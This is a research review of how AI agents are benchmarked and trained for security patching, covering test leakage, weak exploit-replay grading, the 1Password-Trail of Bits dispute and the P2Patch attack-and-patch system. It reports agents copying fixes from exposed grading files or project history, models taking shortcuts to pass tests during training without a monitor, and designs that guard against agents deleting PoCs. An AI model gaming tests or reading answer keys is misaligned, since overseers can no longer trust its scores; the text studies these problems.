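In one case, the agent used its default web tools to search for the function named in the bug report, opened the upstream fix and wrote a patch that followed it. In another, the researchers had deliberately left the project's full history in place. The bug report mentioned that an earlier problem had returned, so the agent looked up the developers' original fix and found almost exactly the change it needed. Both patches passed the PoC replay and the maintainers' test.

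The remaining case came from a mistake in an early version of the researchers' own test setup. The agent could read the grading files, including the upstream fix, and its edits matched that fix word for word. In a full run, this kind of exposure affected about 5% of the bugs.

Le and colleagues do not accuse the agent of cheating by reading the project's history. When an old bug comes back, a developer should check how somebody fixed it before, and an agent that does the same is working well. A benchmark, however, uses old flaws to stand in for new ones. The history may contain useful precedents for a new flaw, but it doesn't contain the fix, so the score includes successes that the agent could not repeat on new flaws.

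Closing one route isn't enough, because an agent without a search tool may still be able to download the project again from the command line. Le and colleagues therefore recommend cutting off network access, replacing the project's history with a single snapshot of the vulnerable version and keeping the grading files where the agent cannot read them.

### Build instructions and readable PoCs

Even without a leak, the same model can score very differently depending on what it is given. Le and colleagues measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.0 in the open-source agent OpenCode. In one comparison they added the project's build and test commands to the prompt, and in another they kept those commands and added the PoC.

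| What the agent received | Bugs | Blocked the PoC | Passed the maintainers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions, C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Build and test instructions, Go | 62 | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Build and test instructions, Rust | 25 | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| PoC as readable source code, Go | 62 | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| PoC as a data file, C/C++ | 25 | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

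The instructions mattered mainly in C and C++, where every project has its own way of building. Go and Rust projects mostly use the same few standard commands, which an agent can guess. Le and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed how much information the agent had more than the quality of its patches, but the figures don't quite establish that. In C and C++, the number of patches that blocked the PoC rose from 18 to 23, and the number that passed the maintainers' test rose by roughly the same proportion, from 7 to 9. With 25 bugs and one run per condition, the two extra passes could be a real improvement or luck.

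The Go result is clearer, with 16 more patches blocking the PoC but only four more passing the maintainers' test. A Go PoC is a short program that shows which function fails and how to call it, so the agent can aim its patch at that call. Le and colleagues contrast this with the C and C++ PoCs, which are mostly opaque data files and made no difference. However, the agent already blocked the PoC on 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, which left almost no room to improve and weakens the comparison.

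Giving an agent build instructions is legitimate, since a maintainer would normally do the same, and the higher C/C++ score may be the more realistic one. But a 20-point difference between two published scores can come from the prompt alone. Le and colleagues ask benchmark designers to publish the exact prompt and to report results both with and without the PoC and build scripts.

### How common these weaknesses are

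Le and colleagues then examined 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use for AI repair. Five have been used to test AI agents, five were made for older repair tools, and three are collections of flaws with nothing to run. None of the five agent benchmarks addressed all nine factors in the survey.

Six of the 13 benchmarks keep the project's complete history, in which an agent can find the upstream fix. SEC-bench is one of them, so some of the near-copies that Shen and colleagues counted there may have come from that history instead of the model's memory. None of the benchmarks cuts off network access, although some restrict the agent to tools that cannot browse the web. SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix judge a patch only by replaying the PoC. No benchmark measures how much its build instructions affect the score or controls for the form of the PoC.

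The survey lists openings that agents could exploit but does not count how often they do. A benchmark that leaves the history in place may still produce valid scores if the agent has no command line to read it with. To judge whether a published score was affected, a reader would have to know the agent's tools as well as the benchmark's name.

### Training on tests that only check the exploit

Developers also use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading program rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

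Suppose a model writes eight patches for one flaw. Four add a check where the program crashed, two correct the root cause, and two fail to stop the crash. A test that checks whether the exploit is blocked gives the six successful patches the same reward. Training then reinforces all six, but the crash-site checks have twice the influence of the root-cause repairs because there are twice as many of them. On the next flaw, the model is a little more likely to patch the crash site. A root-cause repair also takes more searching and gives the model more chances to break something or run out of time, either of which means no reward.

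Those numbers are invented, but models do already tend to patch the crash site. Shen and colleagues examined the 92 SEC-bench tasks whose upstream fix lay outside the functions in the crash report. They found that 64% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed functions in that report and still passed. A PoC-based reward would have reinforced all of those patches.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Developers save transcripts of successful attempts, often made by a stronger model, and train another model to imitate them. If the test accepts a shallow patch, that patch's transcript becomes a training example. Le and colleagues warn about both forms of training, but they did not train a model to see whether the harm occurs.

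Results from many models built for vulnerability repair can't settle the question, because their developers trained them with other rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, reports that several were rewarded based on another model's judgement of the patch or the patch's similarity to the upstream fix, since a program that can be built and tested is often unavailable. SeCuRepair, the system in *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), also uses a reward designed for data without working builds. Similarity is a poor guide to whether a patch works, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also note in *PATCHEVAL*.

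Training a model to find flaws is easier to grade than training it to repair them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model must produce an input that triggers a particular flaw, and the grader checks the type and location of the crash. One crash of the right type in the right place is enough to show success, whereas grading a repair would require confirming that no input can still trigger the flaw.

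In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on repair. They planted 1,034 flaws in 80 C and C++ projects, had a "teacher" model repair them, and kept only the transcripts that passed a check built around the PoC. They then fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 4 models on those transcripts. They tested the fine-tuned models on SEC-bench, which replays PoCs, and on PatchEval, an independent benchmark by Wei and colleagues that covers 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. PatchEval gives one score for blocking the PoC and a stricter one.

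| Model and teacher | SEC-bench | PatchEval, PoC blocked | PatchEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, taught by Gemma 4 31B | 8.7% → 16.0% | 3.9% → 8.7% | 3.9% → 6.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, taught by GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 14.1% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, taught by itself | 58.0% → 64.7% | 14.4% → 15.7% | 12.2% → 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, taught by GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0% → 72.7% | 14.4% → 16.5% | 12.2% → 14.8% |

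The strict score rose in every case, including for a smaller model not shown here, so this training did not make the models worse at repair. The 31B model trained on its own transcripts came closest to scoring higher without producing better fixes. It gained 6.7 points on SEC-bench and 1.3 on PatchEval's PoC score, but only 0.2 on the strict score, which is less than one flaw out of 230. When trained on transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini instead, the same model gained slightly more on the strict score than on the PoC score, so the quality of the transcripts may matter as much as the test that selects them.

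Part of the improvement came from the model testing its work more often. Before training, the 12B model edited code and then tested it in 20.7% of SEC-bench tasks. After training, it did so in 82.7%, but its success rate on tasks where it tested its work stayed flat. Learning to test more often is useful, but it is different from understanding flaws better.

Lbath and colleagues did not train a comparison model on transcripts chosen by a stricter test, so their results can't isolate the effect of the PoC filter. The smaller gains on PatchEval may simply reflect its unfamiliar programming languages. *CVE-Factory* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on repair transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 raised its LiveCVEBench score from 5.29% to 35.79%, an even larger gain. That score alone does not distinguish better habits from better repairs either.

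Wrong patches do get into training data. Rajan examined transcripts that developers had filtered to keep only those that passed the tests, then used to fine-tune a general coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. An AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) of the 873 patches that differed from the reference fix to be wrong. One removed security checks from the part of a program that issues login tokens. Judging by the failure rates on PVBench and PatchBench, filtering by PoC replay alone would let through many more wrong patches.

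It is less clear whether such errors damage the trained model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a controlled comparison of a kind that is missing for security repair. Zhang trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same short programming exercises, using about three tests per exercise to decide the reward for one copy and about 105 for the other. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies finished only 0.20 points apart on new exercises. Wrong programs earned rewards from the first steps of training, and their share did not grow. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong answer, so Zhang thinks training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

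This counts against the simplest version of the warning, since the preference for easy wrong answers did not reinforce itself. But the models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, and the exercises had no misleading clues about where the fault was, as a crash report often does.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides firmer evidence that training can encourage models to look up answers. Researchers at Alibaba trained Qwen-Turbo on general software bugs, with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. Without the monitor, the test score stayed high late in training while the share of solutions reached without shortcuts fell sharply. Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed the tests using a shortcut in an average of 28.57% of attempts, compared with 0.56% for the model trained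 with it. The average share of attempts that passed without a shortcut was 40.22% for the model trained without the monitor and 60.53% for the model trained with it.

When both kinds of pass are counted, the model trained without the monitor scored about 69% and the model trained with it about 61%. A leaderboard based on tests alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. The comparison is somewhat biased in the monitor's favour, because the same system penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. A pass without a detected shortcut could also be a shallow fix.

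Some developers now try to prevent both problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later project history, grading patches in a separate environment and giving no reward when an AI judge found that a passing patch had exploited the tests. Removing the history eliminates one source of copied answers. Crash-site checks are harder to screen out because a model can write one without trying to exploit the tests, and the judge may accept it.

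## The dispute over 1Password's low success rate

In a study that 1Password, a password-manager company, published on August 6, 2026, AI models produced a clean fix in only 26% of attempts. Critics said the evaluators had given the agents bad instructions, stopped them from testing their work and marked correct fixes as wrong. Any of these problems can make a score too low, whereas most of the scores so far have made the models look better than they are.

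Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* was the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new security research team. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the Java toolkit Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. The upstream patch for each flaw had to change several files, functions or code paths.

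All six flaws became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. In Josh Bressers's podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026), Hoodlet said the team chose such recent flaws so that the models would not simply reproduce memorized fixes.

### How 1Password ran the study

Each model worked in three modes: it wrote a patch in a single attempt, could revise the patch with help from a validator, or explored freely. The researchers wrote nine prompts per flaw, which varied in style, instructions, and whether the information about the cause and the right fix was correct. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of mode and prompt, producing 540 patches per flaw. Across all the flaws, the two models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model had sought out the upstream patch, leaving 6,080.

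The models also did the grading. The model that had written a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these totals:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour alone (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
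| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the last group left the flaw open. Only 4.5% of all patches added a new vulnerability, according to the paper's figures, which the critic Davi Ottenheimer quotes in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026).

1Password also rated more than a third of the successful patches as fragile, meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user text could reach a component that evaluates expressions, which let an attacker run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but the right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. A fragile patch like this may hold up, but only if it covers every dangerous character. 1Password reports on its *Off-by-1 Labs*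 page that 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly, which is about two-thirds of the 26% that succeeded.

### What right and wrong guidance did

Published figures on how guidance in the prompts affected fixes seem to conflict. 1Password writes that the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models received only correct information and fell to 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. Ottenheimer, citing the paper, gives a "fix rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Kelly, who relays The Register's account of the paper in a company blog post, gives the same two numbers and adds 50.4% for prompts with no guidance.

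The most likely explanation is that the 65.0% includes fixes that changed the program's behaviour, while the 31% does not. Both sets of figures fit the overall results. Wrong-fix prompts made up 22% of the data, so if 15% of them succeeded, the other prompts must have produced clean fixes about 29% of the time and fixes of either kind about 55% of the time. The 29% is just below 31%, and the 55% falls between 50.4% and 65.0%.

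If so, good guidance helped the models close the flaw much more than it helped them avoid side effects, because about half of the successful patches still broke something else. The numbers for wrong guidance are harder to reconcile. By those numbers, hardly any of the fixes made with wrong guidance changed other behaviour, which would be strange, so 1Password may have grouped the prompts differently for the two calculations. On either account, wrong guidance did a lot of damage.

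### Who the critics are

The security consultancy Trail of Bits replied on September 15 with a post titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Trail of Bits argued that the low headline figure could discourage defenders from using a tool that would help them fix more flaws.

Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute because it partners with OpenAI, which makes one of the two models that 1Password tested. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the partnership, in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The 1Password paper also criticises two patches from the partnership. Trail of Bits accepts the criticism of one, a fix for the web server freenginx.

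1Password also had a reason to want a striking result, since it was launching a research team. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) writes that the 1Password paper's three authors had all joined the company from Trail of Bits, and discloses having worked there too. 1Password released its patches and software, and Trail of Bits worked from that public data, so outsiders can check both sides' numbers.

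Hussain's criticism is mostly about scholarship. The paper claims there is very little prior work in its area and cites only 19 sources, many of them company blog posts. It leaves out Meta's AutoPatchBench and describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review". Hussain also found arithmetic errors and a faulty diagram. These are good reasons to check the paper carefully, but they do not show whether 26% is too high or too low.

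### How much the working conditions lowered the score

Trail of Bits objected that two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. The average therefore depends on how often the researchers chose to give bad advice, and nobody has measured how often developers do so in practice. Some bad advice is realistic, because bug reports sometimes misidentify causes. But those two prompts account for little of the low score. By the calculation above, leaving them out raises the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 29%.

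Another 36% of the attempts came from a mode in which the agent could not build or run the program. This may have mattered more, since an agent that cannot compile its patch may never find a simple mistake. The published summaries do not give a separate clean-fix rate for that mode, but even if none of its patches had been clean, the rate for the remaining 64% of attempts would be at most about 41%.

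The researchers also told agents that received the exploit to stop once their patch blocked it, but the graders then looked for other routes to the same flaw. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still fail. Telling agents to look for other routes might have produced better patches. However, many repair systems stop once the exploit is blocked, so the study may describe those systems fairly well.

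ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, their default settings. Trail of Bits points out that neither ran at its highest setting and that the researchers did not test whether more effort would help. On PatchBench, raising the spending limit fivefold added only about two percentage points to one agent's score, but a spending limit is different from a reasoning setting, and the size of any effect from higher reasoning effort is unknown.

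The choice of flaws probably affected the average most. Clean-fix rates ranged from 3% on one flaw to 60% on another. Replacing the hardest flaw with another as easy as the easiest would have raised the average by nine to ten percentage points. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the six-flaw average at about nine points, so the usual margin of two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 8% to 44%, which thousands of attempts on the same six flaws cannot narrow.

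Mierczuk and colleagues state clearly in the paper that they deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes, so even that range applies only to flaws like these. Yet in the abstract they conclude that highly automated repair is more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them, without limiting the claim to complicated flaws. CyberScoop mentioned that the six flaws were complex, but it too reported the finding as one about generative AI in general.

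### Grading errors in both directions

Human reviewers checked some of the models' grades. Trail of Bits reports that the reviewers agreed with a model's grade of its own patch in 65.9% of cases, and that the two models disagreed with each other on 36.8% of patches. Ottenheimer concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three.

That overstates the problem for some of the results, because the 65.9% figure measures agreement on which of five categories a patch belonged in. A disagreement over whether a sound fix had changed other behaviour therefore counts as a mismatch. People and models agreed 87.7% of the time on whether the patch had fixed the original flaw, and 70.5% of the time on whether it had introduced a new bug. The finding that about half the patches left the flaw open is therefore more reliable than the 26% figure, which also depends on spotting side effects.

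Low agreement also doesn't show whether the errors made the models look better or worse. The critics list several errors, and the largest made the models look better. The clearest case is the Linux flaw known as Copy Fail. The kernel developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (counting one item too many or too few), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders' reference included the first fix but not the correction, so a model could repeat the mistake and still match the reference.

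Mierczuk and colleagues found this themselves when they compared the patches with the corrected kernel code. The error appeared in 248 patches, and the graders had caught it in 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that introduced a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had marked all 224 as clean, the clean-fix rate would fall from 26% to about 22%.

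The graders were also too lenient on Chrome. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Ottenheimer reports that around 40% of the patches that followed the right general design moved the problem into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these patches as clean.

The errors that counted against the models seem to be smaller. The researchers told agents not to edit existing tests, although a correct fix sometimes changes what a test should expect. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ penalised a change the fix was supposed to make. Since ActiveMQ supplied about a sixth of the patches, that comes to a little over 1% of all verdicts.

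Better grading would probably lower 1Password's score, judging by the errors counted so far. Ottenheimer is right that the company should have put these errors next to its headline number, since its researchers knew about them. The charge of disinformation is harder to support, because the researchers published the errors in the same paper and correcting them would have made their result more dramatic.

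### Compared with what?

1Password did not ask human developers to fix the same six flaws. Ottenheimer notes that the paper does examine human fixes in Linux and freenginx, and that both were defective. The Linux fix contained the off-by-one error.

The freenginx bug allowed a script's callback to disappear before the server used it. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that kept the callback available, but it left one of three vulnerable routes open. The freenginx maintainer wrote a separate fix that covered all three. Both fixes introduced the same new crash. If a request timed out, the server discarded it and then released the callback, and releasing the callback could run code that tried to use the discarded request.

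Two failures out of two can't establish how often human fixes fail, especially since these cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong. Trail of Bits examined developers' first attempts to fix 2,265 vulnerabilities that its engineers had reported in consulting work between 2024 and 2026. It found that 283 of these attempts (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The earlier study of human developers found that a similar share of security patches, 12%, were defective, but it also counted patches that added a new vulnerability.

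This 12.5% should not be compared with 1Password's 53.9%. The developers worked on their own software, with detailed reports and both easy and hard flaws, whereas the agents faced six hard flaws, sometimes with wrong information or no way to test their fixes. Trail of Bits also checked only whether the fix resolved the reported issue, so a patch that broke an unrelated feature could count as a success. The company itself says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and conditions.

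Review time also matters to defenders. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewers of AI patches for complex flaws would spend most of their time rejecting them, and that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written one. This is plausible for a fix that spans several files, but much less so for a missing boundary check. 1Password did not measure review time. An average attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, excluding the work of confirming that the patch was correct.

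### Why one side reports 86% and the other 26%

Trail of Bits reanalysed only the attempts in 1Password's data in which the agent could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. In those attempts, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

The 86% figure differs from 1Password's 26% in that it covers about half of the attempts, those with better working conditions, and uses an easier test. A patch counts towards the 86% if it stops one known attack. It counts towards the 26% only if the graders also found no other route to the flaw, no new vulnerability and no unwanted change in behaviour.

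A complete fix has to block the supplied exploit, so the 86% is an upper bound on the rate of complete repair in those 3,067 attempts. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove that a repair is complete. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the figure "far too generous" as a repair rate.

1Password's own totals give a tighter limit. A clean-fix rate of 26.0% across 6,080 patches means about 1,580 clean fixes. If all of them had come from the 3,067 attempts that Trail of Bits selected, the clean-fix rate there would be about 52%. The true rate must be lower, because some clean fixes came from the other attempts. So if the models' grades are roughly right, at least a third of all patches in this favourable group blocked the exploit without being clean fixes.

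The gap between 86% and 26% therefore comes from both the conditions and the test, but more from the test. Counting only the favourable attempts could raise the clean-fix rate by at most 26 points. The other 34 points or more come from counting blocked exploits instead of clean fixes. PatchBench has a similarly sized gap between blocked PoCs and patches that passed every check.

### 1Password's reply

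1Password updated the study on October 26, 2026, but kept the main figures, and notes that Hoodlet was not an author of the updates. It replied to critics that it had modelled constraints developers plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information about the cause. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results.

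The company also now describes the 26% figure more carefully, saying that the models received information "of mixed correctness". The opening paragraphs now include the 31% figure for correct guidance. The post's title now refers to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", after Ottenheimer complained that the original left out "complex".

This answers much of the criticism of the headline. The post does not address the criticism of the grading, and it describes the researchers' expectations differently from the original paper. In the paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they expected the models to leave a flaw open or add a new one more than 30% of the time. According to the updated post, they hypothesised that the models would succeed more than 67% of the time. The results support the prediction in the paper and contradict the one in the post.

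1Password also asked the AI companies for comment. Anthropic replied that models now write patches faster than people can verify them. It recommended running patches to check them instead of only reading them, and leaving the final decision to experts. This is consistent with Trail of Bits' complaint about the attempts in which agents could not test anything.

### Correct fixes that failed for other reasons

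In 1Password's study, the known grading errors mostly helped the models. Two smaller projects produced clearer cases of correct fixes being counted as failures.

In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 20 Python flaws, five tests written by Claude Sonnet rejected valid fixes. Its developer corrected the scores on May 28, 2026, raising each model's success rate by three to seven percentage points, or two to four of its 60 attempts. The change was small, but it made some differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's Laguna models statistically significant.

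Before using each test, the developer checked that it failed on the vulnerable program and passed on the program with the official fix. This shows that the test can detect the flaw, but not that it will accept other correct fixes. To find that out, someone has to try the test on a different correct fix or read the patches that failed.

Limits on the agent can lower a score too. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, each agent had 20 turns and no general command line, partly to prevent it from looking up answers. GPT-5.5 identified that fixing one flaw required limits on the number and size of message headers. It added the settings for those limits on its last turn, so it had no turns left to make the program enforce them. The patch deserved to fail because the flaw was still open, but GPT-5.5 might have repaired it with more turns.

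In the other project, the Northwestern University study of 112 bugs, Le and colleagues found that an agent could lose credit for adding its own test to check a fix, as a careful developer would. The grading script later inserts the maintainers' test by applying a list of line changes written for the original test file. If the agent has already edited that file, the changes may no longer fit. The script then stops with an error, and the evaluators record a failure for a correct patch that would have passed if the agent had not added a test.

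Le and colleagues describe two more problems of this kind. If permissions are too strict, an agent may be unable to install software needed to build the project. Large C and C++ projects can also take so long to compile that the agent runs out of time before it has tested anything. In the results, both kinds of failure look the same as a model's inability to fix the flaw. Le and colleagues don't report how often such problems occur, so their examples can't be used to correct other benchmarks' scores.

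### What the dispute settles

The 26% averages results over six difficult flaws and an arbitrary mixture of good and bad advice, while the 86% counts blocked exploits, so neither is a general success rate for AI repair. Trail of Bits and 1Password disagree less about the patches than their headlines suggest. Trail of Bits has not claimed that most of the patches were complete repairs, and 1Password accepts that better conditions might have produced more complete repairs.

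Some of the remaining questions need only more work on the existing data. 1Password released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded, so security experts could grade a random sample by hand instead of relying on the models' verdicts. It would take new experiments to learn how much raising the reasoning setting helps, how well human developers would do on the same flaws, and how often models cleanly fix the simpler flaws that the study left out.

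## Attacking a fix to find another way in

1Password told its agents to stop once their patches blocked the supplied exploit. A real attacker has no reason to stop there and can read the patch to look for an input it doesn't cover. The automatic tests described so far aren't tailored to the patch in this way. Even PatchBench's extra crashing inputs come from fuzzing the unpatched program.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repair system in which one AI agent writes a patch and another attacks it. The team tested the system on 101 known flaws. In 41% of the runs, the attacking agent found a working attack on a patch that had already blocked the first attack.

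### A human fix that left a gap for nine years

Their opening example is a fix written by people. The Java library plexus-utils, which many users of the build tool Maven depend on, has a function that unpacks archives. File names in an archive can include a path, and a malicious archive can use a path that leads outside the destination folder. The function originally wrote each file wherever its path led.

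In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the full path of the destination folder. This blocked the reported attack and any other path that only climbed further up. But the check compared the two paths as plain text and didn't require a slash after the destination's name, so it treated a file in `/home/anna` as being inside `/home/ann`. An archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the destination's name.

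The developers closed the gap more than nine years later, after someone had independently rediscovered it. Their new check converts both paths to a standard form and includes the separator in the comparison. The problem now has its own number, CVE-2025-67030.

The 2016 developers had understood the flaw and put their check in the right place. Their fix would have passed a test that replayed the original archive. To find the gap, a tester had to work out which paths would satisfy the new check.

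### How P2Patch works

P2Patch starts with a report of a flaw in an old version of a project. The report gives the type of weakness and the relevant places in the code, often with a trace of how an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation. It leaves out the CVE number, the upstream fix and any published exploit, and the agents have no web access. A control program runs every test, so neither agent can declare its own work successful.

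1. The attacking agent tries to turn the report into a working PoC. If three attempts fail, P2Patch gives up on the flaw.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the PoC no longer works.
3. The attacking agent receives the patched program, including the changes, and looks for a bypass, meaning another attack that exploits the same flaw.
4. If the control program confirms that the bypass works, it adds the bypass to the requirements. The patching agent must then block both the bypass and the original PoC. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat up to four times.
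5. The control program replays the earlier bypasses and runs the regression tests. If an old bypass works again, it rejects the patch without another attempt. Two reviewers then read the surviving patches without knowing which model or method produced them.
6. The researchers run held-out attacks on the accepted patch.

The first step is useful because a report may be wrong about whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, and a working PoC shows that they can. The PoC also lets P2Patch handle flaws that don't crash the program, which a sanitizer would miss. For an archive flaw like the one in plexus-utils, the PoC can check whether a file has appeared outside the destination folder.

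Both agents work on the same copy of the target program, so each has a way to cheat. The attacking agent could weaken the program to create an easy bypass, and the patching agent could delete the PoC it is supposed to block. The control program therefore undoes any changes the attacking agent makes to the target program and any the patching agent makes to the PoCs.

### Why a failed run is not a blocked attack

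Running a PoC on a patched program can have three results. The attack works, the attack runs but has no harmful effect, or the run fails for some other reason and is inconclusive.

If a patch contains a typo that stops the program from compiling, the PoC can't start, and no file appears outside the destination folder. A script that only checked for that file would record a blocked attack and give the broken patch a perfect score. A missing test script or a run that exceeds its time limit could have the same effect. An agent that learned this could pass the test by breaking the build.

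Counting these runs as successful attacks would also be wrong, because every technical fault would then look like a security hole. P2Patch gives neither agent credit for them. It accepts a patch only after each required PoC has run and failed to do harm.

In the final scoring, Iranmanesh and colleagues exclude inconclusive runs and report them separately. This is more lenient, because a patch that stopped two of five held-out attacks from running at all would be scored only on the other three.

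### Results on 101 flaws

The flaws come from 61 code repositories. Sixty of the flaws are in Java and 41 are in C or C++. In the main experiment, both agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, running in Claude Code.

The attacking agent found 68 bypasses across 41 of the 101 runs. A system that stopped at the first blocked PoC would have accepted all 41 patches. Patches that blocked the PoC let another attack through about twice as often in these runs as on PatchBench. But the flaws and models were different, so this doesn't prove that attacking the patch works better than preparing inputs in advance.

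Iranmanesh and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on how often the agent found a truly different attack. The control program checks that a bypass works and that it isn't the same command as before, but it can't distinguish a new route from an old attack in a new encoding. The distinction matters less to a defender, because a re-encoded attack that gets past the patch still does damage.

The chance of finding a bypass was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, so it did not fall as the rounds went on. However, only 15 runs reached the third round and eight reached the fourth. These runs had already produced a bypass in every earlier round, so they probably involved flaws with unusually many ways in.

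The researchers wrote two sets of held-out attacks by hand to judge the final patches. The first contains 324 attacks that the upstream fix blocks, with at least one for every flaw. The second contains 66 attacks that still work after the upstream fix, covering the 40 flaws where the researchers could demonstrate such a gap. Each score below is the share of attacks blocked on each flaw, averaged across flaws, and a flaw with no accepted patch counts as zero.

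| Method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attacks the upstream fix blocks | Gaps the upstream fix left |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass from the report | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a working PoC | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With a PoC and repeated attacks (P2Patch) | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The upstream fixes would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, because the researchers sorted the attacks by whether those fixes stopped them. P2Patch's patches missed about 15% of the attacks that the human fixes stopped. The second column doesn't show that the AI patches were better overall, because the researchers had looked for gaps in the human fixes. A similar search of the AI patches could find gaps that the human fixes don't have.

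Most of the improvement came from repeatedly attacking the patch, and that gain was probably not due to chance. The gain from supplying a PoC was small enough that it could have been. On the attacks that the upstream fix blocks, P2Patch scored the same as the single pass for most flaws (81), higher for 17 and lower for three.

In two of the three worse cases, P2Patch had no accepted patch for a flaw that the single pass had repaired. In the third, in the Java library hutool, the first PoC demonstrated one route to the flaw, and the patching agent concentrated on that route. Its patch blocked 20% of the held-out attacks, compared with 80% for the single-pass patch, which the agent had based on the report alone. The attacking agent found no bypass, so the patching agent was never prompted to broaden its repair.

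The single-pass patch for plexus-utils had already blocked the path that survived the 2016 fix, so that gap is not evidence that the repeated attacks helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have worked out the right check or may have seen it in training. Iranmanesh and colleagues cannot rule out that the model saw the fix in training for any of these public flaws.

Neither column measures whether a patch damaged the program. A patch that stopped plexus-utils from unpacking any archive would block every attack on it. The regression tests and the reviewers have to catch such patches, because P2Patch has no equivalent of PatchBench's output comparison. The risk of damage may grow with each round, since the patching agent can often meet a new requirement by making the program reject more input.

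### What the extra attacks cost

P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single pass. The researchers calculate that P2Patch has to run on about seven flaws for a net gain of one flaw whose patch blocks more of the attacks that the upstream fix blocks. Each such gain therefore costs about $12 extra, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time. The median run took about 26 minutes.

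The first rounds of attack on the patch were the most useful. Among the 39 flaws with upstream gaps that the researchers could measure at every stage, coverage of those gaps rose from 45.7% before any attack to 55.6% after one round, 59.0% after two and 61.5% after three. The fourth round added nothing. A project with little money could stop after one or two rounds and keep most of the benefit.

### Other models and repair systems

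The researchers repeated the full process with three other models, using the same model for both agents each time.

| Model | Flaws with an accepted patch | Runs with a bypass | Attacks the upstream fix blocks | Gaps the upstream fix left | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
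| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

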